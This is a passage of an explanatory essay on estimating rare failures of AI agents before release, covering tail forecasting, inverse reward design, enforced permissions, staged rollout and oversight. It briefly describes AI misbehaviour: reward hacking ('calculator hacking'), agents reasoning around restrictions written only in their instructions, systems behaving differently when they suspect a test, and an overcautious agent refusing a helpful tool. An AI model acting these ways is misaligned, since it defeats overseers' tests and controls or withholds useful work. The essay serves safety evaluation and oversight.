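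To show that the office agent makes some disastrous error less than once in ten million sessions, a developer would need 30 million random sessions without that error. Few developers could run that many realistic tests of a new model.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Some newer methods get more information out of each test by measuring how close a model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model shows the unwanted behavior in response to that query. They convert each probability p to a score:

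ψ = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to rarer queries.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries in a 1,000-query test have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above one in a thousand. The line predicts that 1 query in 10,000 will have a probability above about 3%, and 1 in 100,000 a probability above about 18%. A developer who sampled one response per test query would probably have seen no failures.

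Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, which is false when deployment has an unmodeled feature. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what happens then. In one experiment, a model had to protect a password. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The forecast covered the milder attacks but missed the worst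 ones. Forecasts were also too low for all eleven models tested on toxic prompts from real users, where the unwanted behavior was starting a response with an offensive word.

Schwarzer and Niekum note that if a model's behavior on common inputs carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can do better. They therefore retrain the model so that its risk follows the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and the model also leaked less. However, the training needs examples of the rare inputs, and they tested the retrained model only on new sets of the same kinds it had trained on. The method is promising for making known risks easier to forecast, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with a feature nobody has included in the training.

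Other methods estimate small probabilities directly. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activity, sample responses from it, and weight them to correct for the shift, much as Uesato and colleagues did with the simulated car's failures. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals. Each estimate also applies to only one query, and even harmless rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

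*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses. A program generates prompts, keeps the ones with the worst responses, looks for more like them and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold and a tenth of those pass the second, 1% of all prompts pass both. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate the probability of rare, extremely long responses. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical rule, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

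These methods all make the estimate more precise for a specified set of situations, but a developer can't use them to learn how often a feature missing from that set will appear in deployment.

### Treating the reward as evidence about familiar places

An agent could also protect itself by assuming that its designers left something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that favors short routes and penalizes grass. The robot then encounters lava. The reward gives no useful guidance on lava, and a robot that follows it literally drives into the lava.

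In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and considers which other rewards she might have meant. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behavior in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward the robot would earn in the training environment by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at her job. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each candidate for the true reward is, given the written one. A reward that heavily penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior on a map without lava, so the written reward is not evidence for one over the other.

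The robot then has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, a short route takes 6 steps and crosses one patch of lava, and a detour around the lava takes 10. The robot considers it equally likely that crossing the lava changes the score by +20, 0 or −20. On average the short route scores −6 and the detour −10, so a robot that maximizes the average score still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route whose worst possible score is highest. The short route could score −26 and the detour always scores −10, so the robot takes the detour.

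In gridworld tests, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. The benefit was smaller when the reward depended on a classifier trained to recognize dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target before the robot began to plan.

A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot avoiding a giant pot of gold. An office agent with the same rule might refuse to use a new booking system that everyone else finds helpful. The method also requires the robot to solve a full planning problem for many candidate reward functions, and the robot can consider only those that fit the mathematical form its designers chose.

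A more basic limitation is that inverse reward design corrects for an incomplete reward, but in CoinRun the reward for touching the coin was right and the policy had learned something else. The method would help with goal misgeneralization only if the agent planned from the rewards it inferred, and current language-model agents are not built to do that. The method's underlying principle still applies, which is that good behavior in training is evidence only about the situations training contained.

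### Asking, stopping and withholding permissions

An uncertain agent can ask someone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using their method well, because an answer resolves the uncertainty, while caution leaves it in place. In principle, the agent should ask when the expected harm of a mistake exceeds the harm of interrupting. If an unwanted payment is 20 times as bad as an interruption, the agent should ask whenever it thinks the chance of being wrong is above 5%.

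The trouble is that the important situation is rare. Of a million daily sessions, about 100 involve the colleague's card. Suppose the agent asks first in 80% of those, which prevents about 24 of the 30 daily failures. If it also asks in 2% of ordinary sessions, users get about 20,000 needless questions a day, or 250 for each useful one. Many people would start approving requests without reading them. An evaluator should therefore measure how often the agent asks in ordinary sessions as well as in difficult ones.

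The agent also has to notice that something is unusual, and that judgment failed in Anthropic's incidents. It is safer to have an ordinary program require confirmation for certain actions, such as paying with a card that isn't the user's or emailing a new address outside the company. The program applies its rule no matter how confident the agent is. Users get few needless questions because those actions are uncommon.

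Some tasks have no acceptable solution, so the agent needs permission to give up on them. Since Anthropic's research model was much more willing to quit when it had an approved command for doing so, a released agent should have one too. Developers should test that the command works, and the agent should report what it left unfinished so that a person can take over.

Permissions protect better because they limit what the agent can do, instead of the situations it can encounter. If the payment system rejects a colleague's card, the 30 failures a day fall to zero whatever goal the agent has learned, and the block also works in situations no one has listed. Other restrictions leave the agent useful but make its mistakes reversible. It might draft messages for a person to send, or, instead of deleting files, move them to a folder that keeps them for 30 days.

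The calendar, bank or file system has to enforce any restriction on the agent. A restriction written only in the agent's instructions is much weaker, since the agent can misread it or reason its way around it. Even an enforced limit can have a hole, as the misconfigured connection in the security exercises showed. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but it also argues that secure infrastructure can only be one of several layers, so the model has to behave well when the other layers fail.

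Adding safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a permission check and a monitor each miss 1 harmful action in 100, together they miss 1 in 10,000 only if their failures are unrelated. The model's mistaken account of its situation can also mislead a monitor.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a system to a small share of users first and expands only if the results are acceptable. Suppose the office agent's developer starts with 1% of sessions, or 10,000 a day, and waits ten days. At 3 failures per 100,000 sessions, the developer should expect about three failures and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A full release would have caused about 300 over the same ten days.

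If the first 100,000 sessions are clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, so a next stage ten times as large could bring up to about 30 failures. More generally, if the next stage is k times as large, the developer must be prepared to accept about 3k failures. Doubling the number of sessions at each stage limits this to about six, but takes longer.

The calculation relies on early users being typical. If the first customers are small companies where everyone has their own card, the colleague's card will not come up until the agent reaches larger companies. Choosing the first sessions at random from all customers helps with this, but not with features that change over time, such as a rush of purchases at the end of the financial year. It is also sensible to expand permissions and the number of users at different times, because otherwise a sudden rise in failures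 could be due to either.

Someone also has to notice the failures. A colleague will probably complain about a strange charge on a card, but may never find out that the agent revealed a medical appointment. When Williams and colleagues check their forecasts after a release, they also look for types of misbehavior missing from their list. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far, which could warn a developer that a failure is getting close.

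Staged release does little to prevent harm that is intolerable even once, because it finds failures by letting them happen. The agent should not have the permission that makes such harm possible until there is much better evidence.

### Choosing between release, restriction and delay

These pieces fit together in a procedure that an evaluator can follow for each gap:

1. Before testing, set the highest acceptable number of failures per day. Base it on how bad each failure is and whether anyone can undo it.
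2. Multiply the upper bound on the failure rate by a high but plausible frequency for the feature, then by the expected number of sessions.
3. Allow for errors in the test itself. OpenAI's replay method underestimated calculator hacking about 20-fold, and Williams and colleagues estimate that even with test software that matched the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.
4. Compare the result with the limit and choose from the table.

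| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every listed gap is within its limit, the tests can detect a failure planted on purpose, and the system did not behave differently when it suspected a test | Release in stages |
| A gap exceeds its limit or remains untested, but an enforced restriction would prevent the harm or make it reversible | Release with that restriction |
| A gap exceeds its limit and no workable restriction contains the harm, or there is good reason to distrust the tests | Delay |

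The two similar email addresses, one of them outside the company, come up in 1 of 2,000 sessions, so at a million sessions a day the agent will face this choice 500 times daily. After 150 tests without a failure, it could still send as many as ten confidential messages a day to the wrong company. If the developer will accept at most one a day, it needs about 1,500 tests without a failure, before any allowance for errors in the test. Until then, the developer can make a restricted release in which the agent holds messages to new outside addresses for approval. If the failures also included messages to familiar addresses, and the product were useless without email, the developer would have to delay the release.

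This table includes only gaps that someone listed, so even a system that does well on every test should start with few permissions and gain more as evidence from real use accumulates.

A separate team should also check the evidence, because the people who trained the system share the assumptions that produced the gaps and usually want to release it. This team should control the final tests, recalculate the bounds and read a sample of transcripts, including some that the graders passed. It should also be able to add to the list of gaps and to block the release.

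Where a failure could seriously harm outsiders, an independent organization should do this as well. It would need access like that in Anthropic's agreement with METR, which covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. METR's investigation began after the harm, but the same access would be more useful before a release.

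### Can testing before release carry this weight?

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone will not demonstrate the safety of driverless cars in terms of deaths and injuries. They also conclude that some uncertainty will remain even with better methods, and that regulations should be designed to change as the technology does. For language models, Anthropic considers it an open research problem to build alignment tests that give a representative picture of behavior in deployment, and cites this as one reason to pace the development of frontier AI.

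A common reply is that nobody relies on testing alone. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits the RAND problem with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with an assessor's prior confidence. The assessor might start with a modest claim, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many detailed sets of beliefs would fit that claim, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. A carefully engineered car with well-understood brakes then needs fewer test miles than a car the assessor knows nothing about.

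This reasoning is more realistic, but it relies heavily on prior evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had worked on the problem wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. That earlier confidence is difficult to justify for a learned goal. Engineers can explain why a brake should work on an untested road, but they cannot yet explain equally well why an agent that respected limits in training will respect them elsewhere.

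Others worry more about the harm from waiting. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. If the cars improved to about 90% safer by 2035, they would save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. This is a good reason not to demand perfection. The equivalent comparison for the office agent would be with a human assistant, who also sometimes uses the wrong card.

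That argument, however, depends on the cars already being safer than people when they go on sale, and Kalra and Paddock say test driving cannot show in advance that they cause fewer deaths. The harm from waiting also varies. Thousands of people may die on the roads while a safer car is held back, whereas an office can keep paying its own bills for a few more months. Where an enforced restriction would contain the harm, the developer can offer most of the benefits without waiting for the remaining tests.
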